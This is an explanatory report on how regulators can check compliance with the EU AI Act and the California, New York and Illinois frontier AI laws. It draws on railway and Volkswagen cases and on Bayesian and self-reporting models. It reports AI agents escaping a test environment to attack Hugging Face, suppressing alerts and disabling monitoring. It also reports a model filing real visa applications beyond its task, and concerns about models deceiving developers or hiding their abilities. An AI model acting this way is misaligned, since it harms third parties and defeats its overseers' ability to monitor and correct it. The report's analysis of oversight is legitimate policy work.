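# Monitoring Compliance with AI Safety Laws When the Developer Holds the Technical Information

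## What do AI safety laws require, and what can the regulator not see?

AI safety laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to manage the risk of severe harm, for example from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack on its own. The developer is the company that trains the model, which EU law calls the "provider". The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each have such a law. The three state laws cover frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All four laws rely largely on documents that developers write about themselves, and a public authority has to judge compliance mostly from records that the developer holds.

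Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, the document in which it states how it assesses and reduces severe risks. In the framework, the developer promises that before every release it will test whether the finished model, with its refusals switched off, can help with biological weapons, and that outside experts will repeat the tests. When the developer then releases a model, the regulator needs to know whether the developer ran the tests.

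The regulator can read the company's framework and transparency report on its website. The report includes a summary in which the company states that it ran the tests, that the scores stayed below the danger threshold, and that outside experts took part. The regulator can easily spot a missing summary, which is a violation, but cannot verify much from a published summary alone. Someone has to compare the tested model with the one on sale, because a company that tests in March and continues training until May has tested a different model from the one it sells. Someone also has to read the test logs, including the dates, prompts, answers and scores, and find out how many attempts the model had at each task. It also matters whether the company set its threshold before or after it saw the scores, which only drafts of the test plan or messages between staff would show.

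The developer's servers hold nearly all of this information, and the outside experts have their part of it. A cloud company that rents out processors may have billing records showing that something ran on a given night, but not what it was. The regulator has only the two documents that anyone can download.

The regulator cannot count on the test logs still existing. California's SB 53, whose enacted text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The New York and Illinois laws repeat that rule, but none of the three contains a general duty to keep raw test records. EU law is stricter. Article 55 of the AI Act, reprinted in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (deliberate attempts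 to make the model misbehave), so a developer with no record of such tests is in breach even if it ran them.

### The four laws

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for models on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable ones. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Between those dates, the Digital Omnibus regulation amended the Act. *Digital Omnibus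 on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, lists later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, but no rollback of duties already in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widened the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

California passed the first of the three state laws, SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied much of it word for word. New York had passed an earlier version of its RAISE Act in 2025, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed that version before it took effect and replaced it with a text close to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026.

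| | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that place such a model on the EU market: training above 10^25 operations, or Commission designation | Frontier developers (training above 10^26 operations); the fullest duties only for large ones (revenue above $500 million, with affiliates) | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
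| Standing duties | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model and document adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report at each release; send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments; report critical safety incidents; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | As in California, with a framework that describes the company's practice "in detail"; file a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | As in California; file a yearly disclosure statement; hire an independent auditor every year |
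| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General; the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can make rules | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency also receives reports |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
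| Starting date | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits: 1 January 2028 |

The EU ceiling comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*, which requires the Commission to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the 3 percent ceiling is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Under the text of the Illinois Act, only the framework and audit requirements start in 2028, and the rest start with the Act in January 2027. Some summaries differ from the statute, including one in the National Law Review that gives 2028 as the start date for incident reports and transparency reports. For California, the National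 Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms the start on 1 January 2026.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the main penalty clause in each of the three state laws applies only to *large* frontier developers. A young company with little revenue that trains a model above the threshold must therefore make these reports, but the $1 million penalty does not apply if it fails to. Companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models fall outside New York's law altogether, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

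The laws also differ on when in a model's life they begin to apply. The marked-up AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. How far the exclusion limits that duty is open to interpretation, and developers have an obvious interest in a broad reading of the exclusion. The state laws define catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's development and from its use inside the company.

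Even whether a law covers a developer depends on the developer's own records. Nobody outside the company can tell from a model how many operations its training took, and the count under state law includes later fine-tuning. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify them.

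### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify", a name taken from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. Policymakers who act before the evidence is clear may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. Developers also hold much of the expertise. The law therefore lets each developer design its own risk management, requires it to disclose what it does and the evidence behind it, and leaves public bodies to check the claims.

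There is a good argument for letting companies write their own frameworks. A legislature that wanted to prescribe the biology test in the opening example would have to know which test is good and keep that knowledge current as the models change. If officials lack that knowledge, a rule they write may be worse than one the company writes. A published framework at least gives outsiders something to hold the company to, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

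The drawback is that the developer writes the standard by which the state will judge it. A promise to carry out "appropriate testing" is harder to break, and harder to check, than a promise to run a named test on the final version of every model. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, mitigations and internal use, but lets the company decide what to say about each. New York's requirement for a description "in detail" may help, but nobody has enforced it yet.

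SB 53 tells Cal OES to receive and review incident reports, and to take in summaries of developers' own assessments of risk from internal use, but no clause lets it demand the records behind a summary or run its own tests. Ziosi and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the statute's reach when they write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The Attorney General can sue over a materially false statement, but the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so the case may depend on what people inside the company knew at the time. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which gives the state one source of inside information. Otherwise, verification depends on investigative powers from outside SB 53, or on third parties such as the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

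Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. State officials have moved in the same direction. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for safety and security standards and for ongoing oversight of developers.

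### Four kinds of missing information

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. Here, the developer knows facts relevant to its compliance that the regulator does not. The term is useful but slightly too narrow, because a regulator can lack information for reasons other than the developer's silence.

A regulator may lack information because the developer withheld it, because the developer never looked for it, because the regulator cannot interpret it, or because nobody can yet measure it. The biology tests could involve any of these problems. The company may have run the test twice, failed once, and left the failure out of its summary. It may never have tested the final version, and so have no failure to hide. It may hand over every log to an official who cannot tell a hard test from an easy one. Even if the test is excellent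 and the official is an expert, it may be unclear how well a score on test questions predicts the help a real attacker would get, because nobody has a reliable way to measure that. Only withheld information fits the definition of asymmetry neatly. When the developer never looked, it is ignorant too, although only the developer has the means to find out.

**Withheld facts.** In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI, and sued it in November for public nuisance and unfair competition. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his office as saying that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and has not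 answered detailed questions about those incidents. The article also gives a second-hand account of the complaint, which charges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted correspondence. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has published a technical report and an independent one, and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

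If the allegation is right, ordering the company to produce its records would give the regulator most of the missing information, since a company that can count 80 incidents presumably has some record of each. However, all three state laws let a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but it first decides what to redact, and a regulator that sees only the redacted version cannot easily tell whether a redaction is justified.

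A duty to disclose covers only what the developer has found out. SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. It may then be in breach of its own framework, which must describe how it assesses such risk, but the company chooses how often and how thoroughly to do so. Because it must report a summary of any assessment it makes, a cautious lawyer has a reason to recommend fewer or less thorough assessments.

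In the Hugging Face case, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, in The Vanguard USA's paraphrase. A reporting rule could have helped only if staff noticed the signs, because staff who missed them had nothing to report. Later that summer, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. The request suggests that OpenAI does not read the present law as requiring such monitoring. A duty to look for problems, such as the EU duty to evaluate models, can bring out facts that developers would otherwise miss and so could not report, though it leaves open how thoroughly they must look.

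A regulator has difficulty telling whether the developer withheld facts or never looked for them, because the developer's answer contains little information in either case. Bonta's complaint, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), attributes the unknown extent of the violations to OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". It also cites OpenAI's finding that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during a relevant incident, OpenAI may not know the extent of the violations either. A regulator in this position does better to ask what the company was monitoring, and when, before asking what it saw, because the first answer helps the regulator interpret the second.

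**The regulator cannot interpret some facts without specialist knowledge.** The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". By the state's account, the attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents. Even if OpenAI gave California the complete logs, the state would need someone to support that claim from them who knew what a normal test run looks like, and which oddities in earlier runs were warnings and which were normal for experimental software. SB 53 raises a similar difficulty when it counts certain uses of "deceptive techniques" by a model against its developer as critical safety incidents, because it takes a specialist to judge whether a log shows deception or a plain error.

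More disclosure does not solve this and can make it worse, since a small office may receive more than it can review. The developer could explain its own logs, but the regulator would then have to trust the explanation. The regulator needs staff who can interpret the material themselves. The three states have assigned the work to two emergency agencies and a department of financial services, whose existing experts specialize in other fields. These agencies can hire, but developers compete for the same people. One member of the *Trust but Verify* writing group has since moved to Cal OES, and another to the developer Anthropic.

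Some legal requirements depend on facts that nobody can yet measure. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer counts as a critical safety incident only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither the developer nor Cal OES has an accepted method for working out how much one episode of deception raises that risk. In the EU, Article 55 calls for evaluation by standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, yet the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces lets developers rely on codes of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". The problem may also grow. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites an OpenAI research report which found that models become harder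 to supervise as they become more capable.

A regulator can order a developer to produce documents, but it cannot obtain a measurement that does not exist. Disclosure can still help, though slowly, if researchers can compare results from several developers in one place. SB 53 takes a modest step towards this by requiring Cal OES to publish a yearly report, from January 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. In the meantime, a developer may truthfully tell the regulator that it cannot say how dangerous its model is, and the regulator will have to decide whether the developer has tried to find out.

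## How can slow or evasive compliance be told from honest difficulty?

Suppose the regulator asks the developer in the biology example for its test logs within 30 days. The logs arrive after 70 days, and the runs from March are missing. The developer may be hiding a failed test. Or it may have moved its files to a new storage system in April, or given the request to one overworked lawyer. The regulator sees the same delay and gap either way, but should respond differently, because an honest developer needs time and perhaps a clearer question, while an evasive one will use any extra time to its own advantage.

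Slow compliance means meeting a legal duty late, or in stages that are repeatedly delayed. Evasive compliance means arranging conduct, scope or records so that the company seems to meet a duty, or to fall outside it, while defeating the duty's purpose. Both can take several forms, each with a sign that an honest company could also show.

| Pattern | Sign a regulator can observe | Innocent explanation of the same sign |
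|---|---|---|
| Open breach | A required document does not appear on the developer's website | The developer believes that the duty starts later or does not apply to it |
| Delay | A date slips several times, with a new reason each time | The work depends on a supplier, a permit or a test method that is not ready |
| Narrow reading of scope | The developer first states an interpretation that exempts it just when the duty would begin to cost something | The text is ambiguous, and nobody had needed to settle its meaning before |
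| Formal compliance without substance | A report has every required heading but no dates, figures or results that anyone could check | The details are trade secrets or would help attackers, or the law asks for no more |
| Deliberate failure to look | The developer has no results for a risk that its own earlier tests pointed to | No good test exists, or staff thought another risk more urgent |
| False statement | A published claim conflicts with evidence from outside the company | The claim and the evidence concern different versions of the model, or an employee made a mistake |

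Open breaches are the easiest to notice, such as some AI providers' failure to publish the training-data summaries that EU law requires. Deliberately avoiding information is probably the hardest to notice, because the company leaves no record of what it chose not to find out.

No single sign in the table proves whether a company is being evasive or having honest difficulty, but an innocent explanation usually implies something else that the regulator can check. If a supplier caused the delay, that supplier's other customers should be late too. If a rule was ambiguous all along, the company's older drafts and emails should show people reading it as the company does now. The regulator learns most when someone other than the company can confirm what the explanation implies.

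### Delay: positive train control

In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress ordered American railroads to install positive train control, a system that slows or stops a train when its crew fails to do so. The deadline was 31 December 2015. An earlier House bill would have let the government grant two-year extensions, but Congress removed that power from the final law, according to *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015) from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety. The FRA required each railroad to file a plan with dates, amend the plan if the dates changed, and report every year on its progress and any obstacles.

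The railroads' delays were public knowledge before the deadline. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the regulator tell Congress how likely the railroads were to meet the deadline. The regulator reported in 2012 that they probably would not. A year later GAO (2013) found that only one of four major freight railroads expected to finish on time. Three to eight months before the deadline, GAO interviewed 29 railroads for *Positive Train Control* (2015). Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three more could give no date.

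Yet no railroad had amended its filed plan to show a date after 2015, although failing to amend a plan when required carried a fine of $5,000, or $7,500 if wilful. This could have been concealment, but it may have been legal caution. In October 2012 railroads asked the regulator whether it could approve a plan that ran past the legal deadline. The regulator said it could do so only on condition that Congress changed the deadline, and it encouraged the largest railroads to file such plans. A company lawyer might well hesitate to sign a document announcing that the company would break the law. The railroads did not hide the delay itself, since they told GAO that they would be late and their trade association published a report saying the same.

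The outdated plans still left the regulator without realistic dates for judging any single railroad. The yearly reports did not make up for this. Some railroads left out the obstacles they faced, and the regulator's officials admitted to GAO that they could not track progress from the reports.

Many of the obstacles were real, and outsiders could confirm them. Few companies made the equipment. The Federal Communications Commission asked railroads to stop installing certain radio poles while it worked out how to review them for environmental and tribal concerns, and the railroads lost at least a year. But shared obstacles cannot by themselves explain large differences between railroads. In July 2015, the rail regulator's progress table showed that BNSF, a large freight railroad, had fully equipped 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives, while Norfolk Southern had fully equipped none of its 3,400.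 Metrolink, the commuter railroad in the Chatsworth crash, had finished all 109. Kansas City Southern had equipped none of its 614 locomotives and mapped none of its 2,227 miles of track. In several other rows, the regulator had only been able to enter "Information not provided yet".

A zero in one column of the table did not mean that a railroad had done nothing. Union Pacific also had no fully equipped locomotives, but it had installed 1,855 radios. The regulator could use the table to decide which railroads to question first, but not to determine which were acting in bad faith.

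In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 for everyone, and allowed up to two more years for railroads that met six criteria. Senator John Thune told a U.S. Senate hearing in 2018 that Congress had acted amid reports that no railroad could meet the original date, but five railroads in GAO's sample had expected to have the system running on their own tracks in time. GAO had suggested extensions for individual rail lines, with each railroad justifying its request and the regulator verifying it. All four of the largest freight railroads in GAO's 2015 sample preferred a blanket extension. Some of the railroads that favoured case-by-case decisions feared that a blanket extension would let others delay. That fear was reasonable, because a blanket extension gives a company that has barely started the same relief as one that is nearly finished.

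*Positive Train Control* (Fleming 2018), GAO testimony to Congress, describes how the regulator tracked each railroad more closely after 2015. Railroads filed revised plans and reported every quarter. The regulator sent a warning letter to any railroad that had installed less than a set share of the equipment in its plan. That share rose from 50 percent at the end of 2016 to 90 percent by June 2018, and the number of railroads below it fell from 17 to 9. The regulator also fined railroads that missed milestones in their own plans.

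GAO also used a method that did not depend on the railroads' candour, comparing the schedules of 29 commuter railroads with the time the same work had taken elsewhere. The regulator estimated that field testing took at least a year, yet 14 of the railroads planned to begin it less than a year before the 2018 deadline. In *Positive Train Control*, published in March 2018, GAO warned that between 7 and 19 of the 29 might neither finish on time nor qualify for an extension based on advanced testing. This check works even when the people who wrote the schedule believe in it. A regulator could apply it to an AI developer that allows two weeks for a safety evaluation that took other developers two months.

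Even with closer tracking, railroads could satisfy a criterion without getting much nearer to a working system. The law let smaller railroads qualify for the extension through substitute criteria, and the regulator indicated that starting field tests might be enough. Twelve railroads planned to qualify this way, which pushed the slower, more demanding tests into 2019 and beyond. Fleming also mentions a commuter railroad that escaped the duty altogether. It cut one train on one day of the week, which brought its service down to 12 one-way trains a day, and the regulator then granted it an exception for limited operations. It would be unfair to call this cheating, since the railroad used the exception openly and with approval, but cutting that one train is unlikely to have made its passengers much safer.

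By the end of 2018, only four railroads reported that they had finished, and 37 had asked for more time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation*. In December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that positive train control was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The announcement came two days before the final deadline and five years after the original one. The railroads' difficulties were mostly honest, but the delay was still long. The regulator could have learned much earlier which railroads were furthest behind if it had collected comparable figures on each from the start.

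### Evasion: Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions standards in the laboratory. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found far more nitrogen oxides in the cars' exhaust on the road than the laboratory results implied. Regulators later put emissions at up to 40 times the standard. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the excess appeared both in older cars and in newer ones that cleaned their exhaust by a different method. A single faulty part was unlikely to have caused both.

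For about a year Volkswagen blamed various technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice of violation. In December 2014 the company recalled cars for a repair. The California Air Resources Board then tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road. The repair had helped only a little, and none of the faults Volkswagen had suggested could explain the readings.

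The two agencies then made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the emissions. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after that, in September 2015. Kotrba (2015) reported from the EPA's notice that software in the cars detected an official emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test.

Volkswagen's early excuses were plausible, because cars on the road meet conditions that a laboratory test leaves out. An honest manufacturer might have begun with the same guesses. The case against the company grew because its explanations implied that the repair would work, and California could test the repaired cars without relying on Volkswagen. A regulator that had only asked for more documents might have kept receiving plausible technical explanations for another year.

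The threat to withhold certification also gave Volkswagen a reason to answer quickly. Until then it could keep selling cars while it discussed the readings, but without a certificate it could not sell the next year's models. None of the three state AI laws requires approval before release, so a state regulator has no certificate to withhold, and a developer can keep selling its model while it answers slowly.

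Volkswagen's admission covered only cars with 2-litre engines. In November 2015 the EPA issued another notice about 3-litre diesels, which EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes as emitting up to nine times the permitted pollution. Officials at Audi, which made the 3-litre engines, later admitted that the engines contained three undisclosed emissions control devices, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board orders Volkswagen, Audi & Porsche to draft recall plan*. When Volkswagen submitted its plans to repair the 2-litre cars, California rejected them because they had gaps and too little detail for a technical evaluation, according to the Board's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. A regulator that has caught a company in one deception therefore still has to check the company's remedy and ask about products the admission did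 not cover.

### A disputed reading: GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about what a developer's own safety framework meant. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this rating triggered a duty OpenAI had not met. Nolan (2026) reported the claim and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

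According to the Midas Project, the missing safeguards were those meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes other safeguards the company had put in place: training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitoring for suspicious activity, and sending risky traffic to a less capable model. These mainly guard against customers who misuse the model, so they do not address the complaint. SB 53 gave legal weight to a promise that OpenAI had once made voluntarily.

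OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report published with the model, which says that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long stretches) "in conjunction with" high cyber risk. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

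The critics did not accept this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The timing is a sign of a narrow reading of scope, because OpenAI published its clarification together with the model it exempted. An honest company could have done the same if nobody had noticed the ambiguity until a model first reached the High level. Older records would help distinguish an honest clarification from an evasive one. OpenAI's account would be much more credible if its staff had applied the narrower reading in planning documents months earlier, but the reading would look like an excuse if it first appeared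 after someone noticed that the safeguards were not ready.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, OpenAI relied on the model *not having demonstrated* the ability in proxy tests. It was thus less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity, and the autonomy half of its condition decided whether the extra safeguards applied. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as proxy test results far below any worrying level of autonomy. A regulator with the scores could check this fairly quickly.

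The public evidence better supports the view that OpenAI drafted an important rule badly than that it set out to evade the rule. Bad drafting still might not clear the company, because SB 53 has a good-faith exception for some false statements but none for a developer's failure to follow its framework.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation in February. The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. His argument applies more to the later models than to GPT-5.3-Codex, because the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, and their behaviour in July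 cannot show what an older model could do in February. But his argument does make it hard for OpenAI to reuse its February defence.

A watchdog group made the allegation after reading public documents. ARI, an advocacy group, expects enforcement of SB 53 to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI adds that a developer can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. OpenAI could therefore have removed the ambiguity before the release with little legal risk, so its failure to do so looks more like carelessness than intent.

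### How much should one sign count?

An example with invented figures shows how much a late answer should raise a regulator's suspicion. Suppose that 10 out of 100 firms evade their duties, and that 60 percent of evaders answer a request late, against 20 percent of honest firms. Then 6 of the 10 evaders are late, and so are 18 of the 90 honest firms. Most of the 24 late firms are therefore honest, although one late answer raises the probability that a firm is evading from 10 percent to 25 percent.

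The same calculation is easier to extend in odds, using a form of Bayes' rule:

odds of evasion after the sign = odds before × (probability of the sign if the firm evades ÷ probability of the sign if it is honest)

The odds that a firm is evading start at 1 to 9. An evading firm is three times as likely to answer late, so a late answer raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 1 to 3. If an outside expert's records then contradict the firm's account of a test, and such a contradiction is ten times as likely when a firm is evading, the odds become 10 to 3, or a probability of about 77 percent. That is enough to justify a serious investigation, though roughly one such firm in four would still be innocent.

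These results depend heavily on the assumed share of firms that evade, which no AI regulator knows. If only 2 percent of firms evade, a firm showing both signs has about a 38 percent chance of being one of them. If 30 percent do, the chance is about 93 percent. The regulator also has to know how often honest firms are late. It can estimate this by sending every developer the same request on the same day, but the estimate will be rough because there are so few frontier developers. When nearly every firm is late, as the railroads were in 2015, the regulator can learn almost nothing from lateness about which of them are evading.

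The step to 77 percent also assumes that the two signs are independent, meaning that among firms of the same kind, honest or evasive, a late answer makes a contradiction neither more nor less likely. An outside expert's records come close to meeting this condition, because the firm's filing habits do not affect them. A second sign from the firm's own records is usually not independent of the first, because a badly organised archive can make an honest firm's answer both late and incomplete. Suppose the late answer is also incomplete, and that 60 percent of evaders and 20 percent of honest firms give incomplete answers, the same rates as for late ones. If 60 percent of the honest firms that answer late also answer incompletely, against 80 percent of the late evaders, the incomplete answer multiplies the odds of evasion by only four-thirds, and the probability rises from 25 percent to about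 31 percent. Treating the two signs as independent would triple the odds again and give 50 percent.

Reassuring records should be discounted in the same way, because a firm that is hiding something will try to hand over files that look clean. Clean files are therefore nearly as likely to come from an evader as from an honest firm. If 90 percent of honest late firms and 80 percent of late evaders produce them, clean files lower the probability of evasion only from 25 percent to about 23 percent. Volkswagen's laboratory results were even weaker evidence of honesty, because the software ensured that a non-compliant car would pass the test just as a compliant one would.

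## When does it pay a company to report against itself?

A regulator would need to investigate much less if developers reported their own failures. The AI laws require them to report certain incidents, but a developer may not comply if it expects nobody to find out. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report after a model has broken out. Of the factors in that decision, money is the one a law can most easily change.

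### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Suppose a developer learns of an incident that only its own staff know about. If it reports, it pays a reduced penalty *r* (possibly zero) and the other costs of reporting, *c*, such as lawyers' fees and staff time. If it stays silent, it pays the full penalty *F*, but only if the regulator finds out, which happens with probability *p*. A company that weighs only money will report if

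r + c < p × F

Suppose a company that reports itself pays no penalty but bears $5 million in other costs, while one that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. If the full penalty is California's maximum of $1 million for a violation, silence costs $100,000 on average, and reporting costs fifty times as much. More inspectors would not make reporting cheaper than silence, because even certain discovery would cost only $1 million. The EU's maximum penalty is 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Silence then costs $60 million on average, so reporting is cheaper, and it would still be cheaper if the chance of discovery were only 1 percent.

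The EU figure is a maximum, and the Commission may impose much less. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, staying silent costs the company less than reporting whenever it expects a fine below $50 million.

The condition also leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and damage to the company's reputation, which can make up for a weak fine. If exposure after a cover-up would cost the company $49 million more than an honest report, the company breaks even on reporting in California despite the $1 million cap. But a report can itself provoke lawsuits. If those lawsuits cost $20 million, exposure after a cover-up would have to cost an extra $249 million for the company to break even on reporting.

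A regulator's orders can also cost a company more than its fines. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of EU enforcement. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a one-time penalty. A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in about $385 million a week, so a two-week halt to all sales would cost it more in revenue than the largest possible fine. The threat of such an order encourages self-reporting only if the regulator is more lenient with companies that report. If a report is likely to bring the same order, the developer has another reason to keep quiet.

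The condition implies that companies will mostly report what others would have discovered anyway. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the public and to the AI Office. The victim was another company, which could have exposed the attack itself. But if a model deceives its developer's staff during an internal test, nobody outside the company can complain.

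Some reports are harder to explain by fines alone. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The company may have thought this was right, but it may also have thought that the department could trace the applications, or that later exposure would be expensive for a company about to sell shares to the public, which Anthropic applied to do that October. An outsider cannot separate these motives, so one voluntary report is weak evidence of how the company would treat an incident that left no trace elsewhere.

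### A reduced penalty that still deters

The regulator or legislature can set both the full penalty, for companies that are caught, and the penalty for companies that report themselves. In the basic model of *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), the authority inspects people at random, and an inspection always reveals a violation. Violators who report themselves pay a lower penalty and escape inspection. They will report if the lower penalty is no more than they could expect to pay by staying silent, which is the chance of inspection times the full penalty. Kaplow and Shavell show that the authority should set the lower penalty at exactly this amount.

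Suppose that 20 out of 100 firms break a rule, the full penalty is $100 million, and the authority inspects 30 percent of firms. Without self-reporting, it inspects 30 firms and catches six violators on average, who pay $600 million in total. If it charges firms that report themselves $30 million each, all 20 violators report and the total is still $600 million. The authority then inspects 30 percent of the other 80 firms, which takes 24 inspections instead of 30. A firm considering a violation expects to pay $30 million either way, so the discount does not weaken deterrence.

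The authority saves six inspections and learns of 20 violations instead of six. Kaplow and Shavell mention that an early report can also reduce the harm, for example when a company reports a toxic spill in time to contain it. For AI incidents, reducing harm may well be worth more than the saved inspections.

The discount has to be larger if reporting itself costs money. If each firm spends $5 million on making a report, the penalty for firms that report has to fall from $30 million to $25 million. In the California example, the expected penalty for silence is only $100,000, so even waiving the entire $1 million fine would not make reporting worthwhile. The state would have to pay the developer $4.9 million to report.

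The authority also has to keep inspecting the firms that report nothing, because violators report only out of fear of inspection. If the system works as in the basic model, these inspections never find a violation. A legislature looking for savings might then stop them as a waste of money, and firms would no longer have a reason to report.

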